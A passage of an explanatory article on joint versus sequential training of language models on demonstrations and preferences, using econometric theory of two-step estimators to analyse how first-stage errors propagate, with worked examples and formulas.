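# Joint versus sequential training on demonstrations and preferences, and how errors propagate

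## What are joint and sequential training?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. They then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests, which is called post-training. Post-training uses two kinds of data. Some are examples of good behaviour, which the model learns to imitate. The rest are judgements, in which a person or another model marks which of two responses is better, or a program checks whether an answer is correct.

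Sequential training trains a model on demonstrations first and then on preferences. Joint training uses both in one stage to update the same parameters. The choice matters because a second stage builds on the first stage's results, including any errors, usually without any measure of how large those errors are. Econometricians faced the same problem long before language models existed, whenever they estimated one quantity from data and then used the estimate in a second calculation as if it were exact.

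### What each kind of data reveals

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where x is the prompt, y is the response, and θ is all the adjustable numbers in the model. The model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

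A demonstration is a prompt and a response that the model should imitate. Evaluative feedback is a judgement of responses, such as a preference between two, a score or a check of correctness. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a student who wants help answering a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration contains a polite reply with an apology and a new deadline. The preference record contains the same reply and a worse one, which tells the student to just say they were busy.

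Every token of a demonstration carries information about wording, format and length, but a demonstration doesn't show how much worse any other response would have been, or which features of the good one mattered. Demonstrations are also harder to produce than comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that qualities such as tone, harmlessness or creativity rarely have a single correct answer, and that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal response from scratch.

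A comparison shows which of two responses a person preferred, but both may be poor, and a single vote doesn't show how strong the preference was. It also provides little information about responses that nobody compared. People also disagree about which response is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank model outputs for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and those who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A correctness check avoids most of these problems, but it only works for tasks such as mathematics or programming, where a program can verify the answer.

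### The loss functions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training that raises the probability of the demonstrated responses. With α for the model's parameters in this first stage and m for the number of demonstrations, the loss to minimise is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\alpha) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\alpha(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The loss is low when the model gives the demonstrated responses high probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the loss makes the policy match the distribution of responses from the people who wrote the demonstrations. SFT therefore copies how often people give each response, which is not always desirable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not assert it in half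 of its answers about the subject.

Learning from comparisons needs an assumption about how judgements arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has an unobserved reward r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

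Here $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88% of the time. A reward model scores responses, and developers fit it by choosing the reward function that makes the n observed judgements most probable. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can identify only differences in reward.

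The policy should then produce responses with high reward, but an unrestricted search for reward is dangerous, because a fitted reward model is reliable only near the kind of responses it has seen. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a fixed model, the reference policy:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

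The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the weight of this term, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Developers usually optimize this objective with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, receives scores for them and is updated to make high-scoring responses more likely.

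If the policy could take any form at all, the objective would have an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is 1. The rescaling factor is intractable for real language models, but it cancels in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. For any two responses y and y′ to the same prompt,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} + \frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\beta}.$$

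The final log-odds are the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation round. They solved it for the reward difference, put the result into the Bradley-Terry model and obtained a loss that contains no separate reward model. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,j} \mid x_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,j} \mid x_j)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,j} \mid x_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,j} \mid x_j)}\right).$$

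Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is large for pairs that the current policy, measured against the reference, still ranks incorrectly, and it shrinks once the ranking is clearly correct.

DPO and the penalised objective are not always interchangeable. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy problem with three responses. The reference policy gives the third response zero probability, and the only data show the first beating the second. Reinforcement learning under the penalty puts all the probability on the first response, but the DPO loss is just as low for policies that move much of it to the third, about which there is no information. The loss depends only on the compared pair, so minimising it does not determine the third response's probability.

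### The sequential pipeline

The order familiar today goes back to the InstructGPT models, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022. They applied methods from earlier work on summarisation and on continuing text in a given style to a broad range of requests. First they fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next they collected rankings of four to nine responses per prompt for 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model on pairwise comparisons from those rankings. Finally, they optimised the fine-tuned model against that reward on 31,000 further prompts, with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

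SFT provides three inputs to the later stages. The first is the starting weights. Preference training starts from the SFT model, and at OpenAI the reward model did too. The second is the reference policy. In the notation above, $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi_{\hat\alpha}$, where $\hat\alpha$ is the first-stage estimate, which is held constant in the DPO loss. Third, SFT models often generate the responses that people or models compare. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved outputs of SFT models, and the standard recipe for DPO samples both candidates from the reference policy.

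Recipes depart most freely from the last of these three links between the stages. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, built part of their preference data by comparing completions from their own SFT model with completions from other models. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, went further. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs took both completions from outside models, the preferred one from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Such pairs remove the last link but leave the other two in place.

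Training in stages is still the normal practice in open recipes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, found in a survey of the field that developers usually apply the two methods one after the other, though research on hybrids is growing fast. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and published scores after each stage. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 66.2 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after SFT, 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, its score fell from 83.9 to 80.6 after DPO, then rose to 89.0 after reinforcement learning. They also found that reinforcement learning improved results more after DPO than directly after SFT. These scores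 are evidence that training in stages works, but they don't show whether it works better than joint training, because there was no joint run on the same data.

The stages after SFT can come in different orders. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, trained an open Swiss model family with reinforcement learning before DPO, and added a final stage that trains the smaller of its two models on a published charter of values. In that recipe, SFT affects DPO only indirectly, through the model that reinforcement learning produces. A few models skip SFT. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tracks several open models across checkpoints, includes a variant of Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model. Commercial developers usually run the pipeline more than once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems that repeatedly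 update their preference data and reward models.

### Forms of joint training

Zeng and colleagues ask why SFT and reward learning are separate stages when both maximise the likelihood of human choices. Researchers have merged them in several ways.

The simplest is a weighted sum of the two losses, with the same parameters in both:

$$L_{\text{joint}}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta).$$

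This is SFT alone at λ = 0 and DPO alone at λ = 1; regularised preference optimisation (RPO) is a method of this type. A second approach alternates between updates on demonstrations and on feedback. The alternation can follow a schedule or, in one method that Jiang and colleagues describe, switch to demonstrations whenever the model's own attempts score below a threshold. A third approach fits one reward to both kinds of data and optimises the policy against it. Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF) does this by counting a demonstration as evidence that the expert chose that response over all the alternatives. Finally, demonstrations can be used within reinforcement learning, for instance by giving the model the start of a correct solution to complete.

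The distinction between joint and sequential training is less sharp than these descriptions suggest. A weighted sum that contains the DPO loss still needs a reference policy, which usually comes from an earlier round of SFT. When Zeng and colleagues compared RPO and AIHF with other methods, every run started from a model that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic dialogues, and the joint methods then used a version of UltraChat again as their demonstrations. The experiment therefore tests joint training after SFT, not joint training in place of it. Conversely, InstructGPT was trained in sequence, but in its last stage Ouyang and colleagues mixed in some of the original pretraining loss to limit forgetting, in which a model loses during a later stage what it learned in an earlier one.

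### Two datasets or one

Discussions of joint training often treat two statistically different situations as one. In the first, a developer has m demonstrations from one source and n comparisons from another. Each dataset contains evidence that the other lacks, and if the two samples are independent, a chance error in the demonstrations does not make the same error more likely in the comparisons.

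In the other situation there is only a preference dataset, and the winning responses also serve as demonstrations. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting the reference policy to the preferred responses and then running DPO on the same pairs. ORPO, a loss that combines imitation and preference in a single stage, also takes its demonstrations from the winners. The email example has this form, since the polite reply appears in both records. Here the demonstrations add no new judgements, because each is already in the data as the winner of a comparison. An unlucky sample therefore distorts both losses. A winner is also only the better of two candidates, which is weaker evidence of a good response than an expert's own answer.

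Real recipes can fall in between. Lambert and colleagues drew the prompts for both stages from one large pool, about 939,000 for SFT and 425,000 for DPO, but collected new responses and judgements for the preference data. Some methods also turn demonstrations into comparisons by pairing the expert's response, as the winner, with one the model wrote.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. Experts wrote 100 demonstrations, 80 showing A and 20 showing B. Separately, judges compared A with B 40 times, and A won 30 times. This is the case of two datasets, with m = 100 demonstrations and n = 40 comparisons. If the developer had only the comparisons, the 40 winning responses would serve as the demonstrations, 30 of them A and 10 of them B, and the data would not include the experts' 80 to 20 split.

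## How does first-stage error spread through a two-step estimator?

In that example the demonstrations favour A by 80 to 20, so the estimated log-odds of A over B are log 4, or about 1.39. Another 100 demonstrations from the same experts would probably split a little differently; a split of 76 to 24, for instance, would give 1.15. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples, is about 0.25 here. The next stage uses the estimate of 1.39 without accounting for this error.

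DPO is what econometricians call a two-step estimator, a procedure that uses a first estimate as an input to a second. In the 1980s and 1990s, econometricians worked out how errors in the first estimate affect the second, and most of the answer follows from a single first-order approximation.

### Generated regressors

The problem came up when economists studied how people respond to things that nobody records, such as expectations. Suppose an economist wants to know how spending responds to expected inflation. She could fit a model that predicts inflation from past data, then use its predictions as an explanatory variable in a regression of spending. Pagan (1984), in *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*, named such variables "generated regressors". Hahn and Ridder (2010), in *The Asymptotic Variance of Semi-parametric Estimators with Generated Regressors*,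 credit Pagan with working out how much the error in these variables adds to the variance of the regression coefficients.

If predicted inflation swings 10% too widely, the second regression matches the same movements in spending to larger movements in expectations. It therefore understates the response of spending by about 9%, since 1/1.1 is roughly 0.91. The regression output does not show this error, because standard software computes the standard error as if the predictions were recorded data.

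Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, showed that hypothesis tests are biased "even in large samples" when their standard errors ignore first-stage error. If both samples grow together, the reported and omitted uncertainty shrink at the same rate, so the omitted share of the total stays the same. Murphy and Topel gave a general method for calculating correct standard errors, which also works where joint estimation, which fits all the parameters at once, is too hard to compute. In two examples from research of the time, the correction had a major effect on the tests.

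Many researchers kept ignoring the problem. Hoffman (1987), in *Two-Step Generalized Least Squares Estimators in Multi-equation*, complained that economists still often treated generated regressors as ordinary ones. Terza (2016), in *Simpler standard errors for two-stage optimization estimators*, observed that applied researchers often report the uncorrected second-stage output from their software, although textbooks had covered the theory for years.

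### The variance formula

Newey and McFadden (1994), in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, derive the effect for a very broad class of two-step estimators. They start from the fact that most estimators solve an equation. To minimise a loss, for example, one looks for the point where its derivative is zero, and that derivative is an average over the observations. The second-stage estimate $\hat\theta$ therefore solves

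$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g(z_j, \hat\theta, \hat\alpha) = 0,$$

where $z_j$ is one second-stage observation and g is its contribution to the derivative. The first-stage estimate $\hat\alpha$ appears inside g as a fixed number. If θ is a list of parameters, there is one such equation for each of them.

Write $\theta_0$ and $\alpha_0$ for the true values. At these values g averages zero over the whole population, but in a finite sample its average, $\bar g$, differs a little from zero by chance. If both estimates are close to the truth, a straight line is a good approximation to the left-hand side of the equation:

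$$0 \approx \bar g + A(\hat\theta - \theta_0) + C(\hat\alpha - \alpha_0).$$

A is the average derivative of g with respect to θ, and C is its average derivative with respect to α. Solving for the error in θ gives

$$\hat\theta - \theta_0 \approx -A^{-1}\bar g \;-\; A^{-1}C(\hat\alpha - \alpha_0).$$

The term with $\bar g$ is the sampling error that would remain even if we knew $\alpha_0$ exactly. The other term is the first-stage error, $\hat\alpha - \alpha_0$, multiplied by $-A^{-1}C$, where $C$ measures how strongly the second-stage equation depends on the first-stage parameter. $A$ measures how sharply the second-stage data determine $\theta$. Both terms contain $A^{-1}$, so a small $A$ magnifies both errors.

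The variance follows from this line. Let Ω be the variance of g for a single observation, so that $\bar g$ has variance Ω/n. Let V/m be the variance of the first-stage estimate. (For the log-odds of A over B in the running example, V is 6.25 and V/m is 0.0625, the square of 0.25.) If the two samples are independent, the variances of the two terms add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx A^{-1}\left[\frac{\Omega}{n} + \frac{C V C'}{m}\right] A^{-1\prime}.$$

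The prime marks a transposed matrix. With one parameter in each stage, the expression is simply $(\Omega/n + C^2V/m)/A^2$.

Newey and McFadden treat the case in which both stages use the same sample. Seya and Taguri (2026), in *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment*, derive the version for two independent samples, which applies when demonstrations and comparisons come from different sources. With independent samples, first-stage error never reduces the uncertainty of the final estimate, so ignoring it gives an uncertainty that is either correct or too low.

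The approximation requires a smooth function g, an invertible A, and two estimates close enough to the truth for the straight line to be accurate. The formula is then easy to use, because sample averages at the estimated values can replace A, C and Ω, and standard software often reports everything except C. *did2s* (Butts and Gardner, 2021) includes the correction in a software package for measuring the effects of policies that different places adopt at different times. The first stage estimates what would have happened without the policy, using only observations from before it took effect, and the second compares actual outcomes with that estimate.

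Newey and McFadden also show that stacking the equations of both stages and solving them as a single system gives the same result. The method extends to any number of stages, so in principle it also covers a pipeline in which a fine-tuned model is used to build a reward model, which is then used to train a final policy.

### How much the first stage adds

Suppose a laboratory scale adds an unknown constant α to every reading. A technician averages m readings of the empty scale to estimate α, then subtracts that from the average of n readings with an object on the scale to estimate the object's weight θ. The second-stage equation sets the average of θ + α − w to zero, where w is a reading with the object on the scale, so A and C are both 1. Ω and V are also 1 because every reading has a random error with variance 1. The formula gives the weight estimate a variance of 1/n + 1/m.

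A technician who treats the estimate of α as exact will report a variance of 1/n. The table shows the consequences, including how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true weight.

| Readings with the object (n) | Readings of the empty scale (m) | Reported variance | Actual variance | Ratio | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 1.1 | 94% |
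| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 11 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 10,001 | 1.6% |

The omission barely matters when there are ten times as many calibration readings as weighings, but with a tenth as many, the actual variance is 11 times the reported one. The actual variance stays above 1/m however many weighings the technician makes, and 1/m is 0.01 when m is 100. In that case, going from a thousand weighings to a million lowers the actual variance by only 9% but lowers the reported variance a thousandfold, so the reported interval narrows around a wrong value. If all readings take the same effort, the technician should split them evenly between the empty scale and the object.

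For one parameter in each stage, the ratio is $1 + (n/m)\,C^2V/\Omega$. It depends on the relative size of the two samples, not their absolute size. With m = n, it is 2 at any sample size. Murphy and Topel made this point about large samples. Seya and Taguri note that first-stage error becomes negligible if m grows much faster than n, but add that this may not be realistic.

Simulations show the same pattern in messier problems. In *Two-Stage Estimation of Population Abundance with Robust Inference under Interacting Survey Protocols*, Ohkubo, Eguchi and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of parasites on squirrels. Combing a squirrel is quick but misses some parasites and destroys others. Shaving it finds nearly all of them but can take a day. Their first stage estimates how many parasites each squirrel would have had without the combing, and the second uses that number to estimate the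 share that combing detects. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 24 combinations of sample size and true values. Intervals that accounted for first-stage error contained the true detection rate close to 95% of the time, and intervals that ignored it did so less often.

In other cases the correction is small. Terza re-examined data on smoking in pregnancy and birthweight. Women who smoke more may differ in other ways that affect their babies, so the first stage predicts cigarettes per day from the parents' schooling, family income, cigarette taxes and similar variables. The second stage includes the unexplained part of smoking as a control. Ignoring the first-stage error changed the test statistics by nearly 9% on average. An error of that size would alter few conclusions, but confirming that it is small requires estimating C and V.

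### Errors that more data does not remove

So far the first-stage error has been a matter of chance. A first stage can also be wrong systematically, because its model is misspecified or because its data come from the wrong population. With unlimited data, $\hat\alpha$ then settles at $\alpha_0 + \delta$ instead of $\alpha_0$. By the same straight-line approximation, the second-stage estimate settles at about

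$$\theta_0 - A^{-1}C\,\delta.$$

This expression contains neither m nor n. If the technician leaves a 0.2-gram slip of paper on the scale during calibration, the final weight will be 0.2 grams too low, whether there are a hundred readings or a million. With a million readings of each kind, the correct standard error is about 0.0014 grams, so the bias is about 140 times as large. The Murphy-Topel correction doesn't help, because it only accounts for how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure with the paper still on the scale.

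In the inflation example, $-A^{-1}C$ equals $-\theta_0/\alpha_0$, where α is the factor that converts past data into expected inflation. A first stage that overstates α by 10% should therefore lower θ by 10%. The exact figure was 9%, because the formula is only a linear approximation. The gap grows with the first-stage error, so when the first stage is badly wrong, the formula gives only the direction and rough size of the change in θ.

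First-stage bias and variance both reach the second stage through the matrix $A^{-1}C$. Newey and McFadden use this to derive a test for whether estimating the first stage affects the second-stage standard errors. Under some technical conditions, it does if and only if a first-stage estimate that converged to the wrong value would make the second-stage estimate converge to the wrong value too. You can often check this without algebra.

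Their example is a method that the economist James Heckman introduced for studying wages. Researchers observe wages only for people who work, and those people may differ from the rest in ways that affect pay. The first stage estimates each person's probability of working, and the second adds a correction term based on that probability to the wage regression. Errors in the probabilities carry over into the correction term and generally into the wage coefficients, so the standard errors need adjusting. They need no adjustment if people who work don't differ from the rest in this way, because the true coefficient on the correction term is then zero, C is zero as well, and errors in the term do no harm. A researcher can therefore use unadjusted standard errors to test whether the correction is necessary.

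### When both stages use the same data

Independent samples made the variance calculation easy because the errors of the two stages had nothing to do with each other. If both stages use the same n observations, an unusual observation affects both. Let ψ be the effect of one observation on the first-stage estimate, scaled so that $\hat\alpha - \alpha_0$ is approximately the average of ψ. Let K be the covariance between g and ψ. The variance becomes

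$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}A^{-1}\big[\Omega + CVC' + KC' + CK'\big]A^{-1\prime}.$$

The two terms with K can have either sign. When A, C, Ω and V are all 1, the variance is (2 + 2K)/n. It is 2/n if the errors are uncorrelated and 3/n if their correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of −0.5 it is 1/n, the same as if α were known. Below −0.5, estimating α gives a lower variance than using its true value.

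Statisticians discovered an important case of this kind in the study of treatment effects. *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* (Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, 2003) explains it with a simpler problem. A survey is meant to estimate the population average of some quantity, but it records the quantity only for people picked at random, each with a known probability of 1/2. To compensate, the statistician can divide each recorded value by either this known probability or the share of people actually picked.

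In an extreme case, 100 people all have the value 10, each has a 0.5 probability of being picked, and chance picks 55 of them. The recorded values add up to 550. Dividing by the true probability of 0.5 gives an estimated total of 1,100, or an average of 11. Dividing by the observed share of 0.55 gives 1,000, or the correct average of 10. The observed share is 10% above the true probability because chance picked 10% more people than expected, so dividing by it cancels the error.

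The formula gives the same result. For one person, Ω and $C^2V$ are both 100, but the covariance terms sum to −200, so the total is zero. If the statistician had instead estimated the probability from a separate group of 100 people, there would be no covariance and the total would be 200, twice the variance with the true probability. Estimating the probability can therefore remove the error or double the variance, depending on whose data the estimate comes from.

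Real values are not all equal, so the cancellation is normally incomplete. Hirano and colleagues study the case where people fall into two groups and the observed share within each group serves as the estimated probability. Using the true probability still gives a higher variance than using the estimated one, unless the quantity averages zero in both groups. They then prove a more general result for the propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics receives a treatment. Weighting people using a sufficiently flexible estimate of this score achieves the lowest variance possible without further assumptions about the data, even in a randomised experiment where the true score is known.

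The gain is less paradoxical than it seems, because the estimator with the true probability ignores information about how many people the survey actually picked. Estimating the probability brings that information back in. Newey and McFadden give a general condition for this gain: the first-stage equation must be the derivative, with respect to α, of the log-likelihood of the full model. The term $CVC'$ then enters the variance with a minus sign instead of a plus. They describe such cases as "somewhat rare" and show that the variance falls only if the second-stage estimator was inefficient to begin with.

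Accounting for the first stage therefore does not always raise the variance, as textbook examples can imply, though it does in many standard applications. Terza finds that, for the regression models in question, the covariance terms vanish when the second stage uses maximum likelihood or nonlinear least squares, the two most common choices. The remaining terms can only add to the variance.

For a language model, the source of the data determines which formula applies. If the demonstrations and comparisons are independent, the formula has no covariance term, and noise in the demonstrations can only make the result noisier. When a developer fits the reference policy to the winning responses and then runs DPO on the same pairs, the formula includes a covariance term whose sign depends on the details of both losses.

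### Orthogonality

In every formula above, first-stage error affects θ through C. If C is zero, small first-stage errors leave the second-stage solution unchanged to first order. This property is called orthogonality. Seya and Taguri identify it with Neyman orthogonality, which Chernozhukov and colleagues made the basis of a general method for using machine learning in the first stage.

In large samples, an orthogonal estimator has the same second-stage variance as if α were known, so the ordinary standard errors are correct. Its bias is also much smaller than an ordinary estimator's, because it depends on the square of the first-stage error. Suppose a first-stage error of δ shifts the estimate of θ by δ in an ordinary estimator and by δ² in an orthogonal one. An error of 0.1 then shifts the ordinary estimate by 0.1 and the orthogonal one by 0.01.

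Orthogonality matters most when the first stage is a flexible model that learns slowly. The error of a simple average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 observations. A flexible model's error might shrink only like $1/m^{1/4}$, which is 0.1 for the same number. In an ordinary estimator, that 0.1 would be much larger than the second stage's sampling error. In an orthogonal estimator, the first-stage error enters as its square, 0.01, which is about as large as the sampling error. If the first stage learns even slightly faster, its effect becomes negligible relative to the sampling error as the samples grow. Doubly robust preference losses are designed to provide similar protection for language models.

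Some estimators are orthogonal without special design. In weighted least squares, the first stage estimates how noisy each observation is, and the second gives noisier ones less weight. As Newey and McFadden note, wrong weights make the result less precise but don't move it away from the true value, so C is zero.

Hahn and Ridder give an example in which the property is easy to miss. An economist constructs a variable from a first-stage estimate, uses it in an ordinary regression, and then averages the regression's predictions over the sample. An error in the first stage changes both the constructed variable and the regression coefficients, but the two effects on the average cancel, because the average prediction of a least-squares regression with an intercept always equals the average outcome. Finding C in a three-stage process therefore requires letting the middle stage adjust to the error,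 since a calculation that holds it fixed can show an effect that doesn't exist.

Seya and Taguri studied a method for clinical trials with the same property. Its first stage uses records of earlier patients to predict how each participant would do without the treatment. The second stage compares treated and untreated participants while adjusting for those predictions. Random assignment ensures that the two groups have the same predicted outcomes on average, so even poor predictions don't bias the estimated treatment effect. In large samples, the variance of that estimate is the same whether the prediction model is known or estimated, even by machine learning, as long as the estimated model's average squared error goes to zero.

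Ignoring the first stage is justified only for the treatment effect's standard error, and only in large samples. For the other coefficients in the same regression, standard errors that ignore the first stage are generally too small. When there are few historical records, Seya and Taguri recommend that cautious analysts use a variance estimate that includes the first stage.

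## When is joint estimation more accurate than two-step estimation?

A two-step estimator estimates α from the first dataset and never revises it, even if the second dataset also contains information about α. Joint estimation uses that information by fitting both parameters together to all the data. In large samples, this makes the estimates at least as precise as two-step estimates if the whole model is correct. If part of the model is wrong, a joint fit can distort parameters that a two-step fit would have estimated correctly.

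### Full-information maximum likelihood

The standard joint method is full-information maximum likelihood. As Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, explains, the analyst writes down one joint distribution for all the outcomes and then chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. With two independent samples, the logarithm of that probability is a sum:

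$$\ell(\alpha,\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\log f_1(u_i;\alpha) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\log f_2(z_j;\theta,\alpha).$$

Here $u_i$ is a first-stage observation and $z_j$ is a second-stage observation. The two-step method maximises the first sum over α, then holds α fixed and maximises the second sum over θ. The joint method maximises the total over α and θ together. It moves α away from the value that best fits the first dataset whenever doing so improves the fit to the second dataset more than it worsens the fit to the first.

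In *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, Newey and McFadden prove that no estimator in a very broad class has a lower large-sample variance than maximum likelihood. The argument is short for a single parameter. Let s be the score, the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood. Take any estimator that sets the sample average of some function g to zero, where g averages zero in the population at the true parameter value, whatever that value is. Differentiating this condition shows that A, the average derivative of g, equals minus the covariance between g and s. The estimator's variance, $\Omega/(nA^2)$, then becomes

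$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\Omega}{n\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,s)^2} = \frac{1}{n\,\rho^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

where ρ is the correlation between g and s. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the variance can't fall below $1/(n\,\mathrm{Var}(s))$. Maximum likelihood reaches this limit because its g is the score itself. An estimator with a correlation of 0.9 has a variance 23% higher. The proof for several parameters has the same structure, and it covers two-step estimators because their equations can be stacked into one system.

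### How information adds up

Statisticians call Var(s) the Fisher information in one observation. The log-likelihoods of independent observations add up, so their information does too, and the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the total. If one source can estimate a shared parameter with variance 4 and another with variance 1, they contribute information of 0.25 and 1, for a total of 1.25 and a combined variance of 0.8.

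The second dataset doesn't always add information. In the laboratory scale example, readings with an object on the scale average α + θ. For any value of α, some weight θ fits those readings equally well, so they provide no information about α on its own, and the joint and two-step estimates are identical.

That changes if the technician also weighs two identical objects together. Suppose there are 100 readings of the empty scale, 100 with one object and 100 with two, each with an error variance of 1. The loaded readings are now enough to estimate the offset α, because doubling the load doubles the weight but leaves the offset unchanged. That estimate has a variance of 0.05, the same as an estimate from 20 readings of the empty scale. The joint estimate of α therefore has a variance of 1/120, or 0.0083, compared with 0.01 for two-step estimation. The variance of the estimated weight falls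 from 0.0056 to 0.005.

### Reasons to estimate in two steps

Gains of this size may not justify the extra assumptions. Newey and McFadden note that methods that use only part of the model are easier to compute and less sensitive to misspecification. Murphy and Topel also note that a researcher may not want to commit to a joint distribution for the unobserved influences in both stages.

Joint estimation can gain accuracy by specifying how the errors in the two stages vary together. *Standard Error Correction in Two-Stage Optimization Models* (Rios-Avila and Canavire-Bacarreza, 2017) fits Heckman's wage model in three ways to example data on 2,000 women. Full maximum likelihood, which specifies how the unobserved influences on working and on wages vary together, gave the coefficient on the correction term a standard error of 0.42, against 0.61 for two-step estimation, or about half the variance.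 For the effect of education on wages, the standard errors were almost equal, at 0.053 and 0.054. The third method was also joint, but it maximised the sum of the two stages' log-likelihoods as if the errors were independent. Its standard error for the correction term was 0.62, no better than two-step estimation. It was also hard to fit without good starting values, and fitting it took a combination of two optimisation algorithms.

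The other reason is that two-step estimation keeps errors in the second-stage model out of the first-stage estimate. Suppose the scale's spring stiffens, so that readings with two objects are 0.3 grams too low. The second-stage model is then wrong, but the readings of the empty scale are unaffected. Mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, measures the total error.

| | Two-step | Joint |
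|---|---|---|
| Bias in the offset α (grams) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bias in the weight θ (grams) | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Mean squared error of α | 0.0100 | 0.0108 |
| Mean squared error of θ | 0.0200 | 0.0275 |

The two-step estimate of α is still correct because it doesn't use the faulty readings. The joint fit raises α to fit them, which lowers its estimate of the weight further. A defect of 0.3 grams, less than a third of the random error in a single reading, is enough to make the joint fit less accurate for both parameters.

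Two-step estimation keeps second-stage errors from affecting the first stage, but not the reverse. If the empty-scale readings were the faulty ones, the two-step method would pass their full error to the second stage, whereas a joint fit would use the loaded readings to correct part of it.

### How much bias can pooling tolerate?

The trade-off is easiest to see with one parameter and two independent estimates of it. The trusted estimate has variance $v_P$ and no bias. The other has variance $v_D$ and an unknown bias b. (The letters anticipate preferences and demonstrations.) An analyst who believes that both are unbiased weights each by its information, the inverse of its variance. The second source then gets the weight

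$$w = \frac{v_P}{v_P+v_D}.$$

The pooled estimate has variance $v_Pv_D/(v_P+v_D)$ and bias $wb$, so its mean squared error is

$$\frac{v_P v_D}{v_P+v_D} + \frac{v_P^2\,b^2}{(v_P+v_D)^2}.$$

The trusted source alone has a mean squared error of $v_P$. Pooling lowers the variance by $v_P - v_Pv_D/(v_P+v_D)$, which simplifies to $v_P^2/(v_P+v_D)$. It pays only if this reduction exceeds the squared bias that it brings in, and dividing both sides by $v_P^2/(v_P+v_D)^2$ leaves

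$$b^2 < v_P + v_D.$$

If $v_D = 1$ and $v_P = 4$, the second source gets 80% of the weight, and pooling reduces mean squared error as long as the bias is below √5, or about 2.24. The trusted source alone has a mean squared error of 4. The pooled estimate has an error of 1.44 at a bias of 1, 3.36 at a bias of 2, and 6.56 at a bias of 3.

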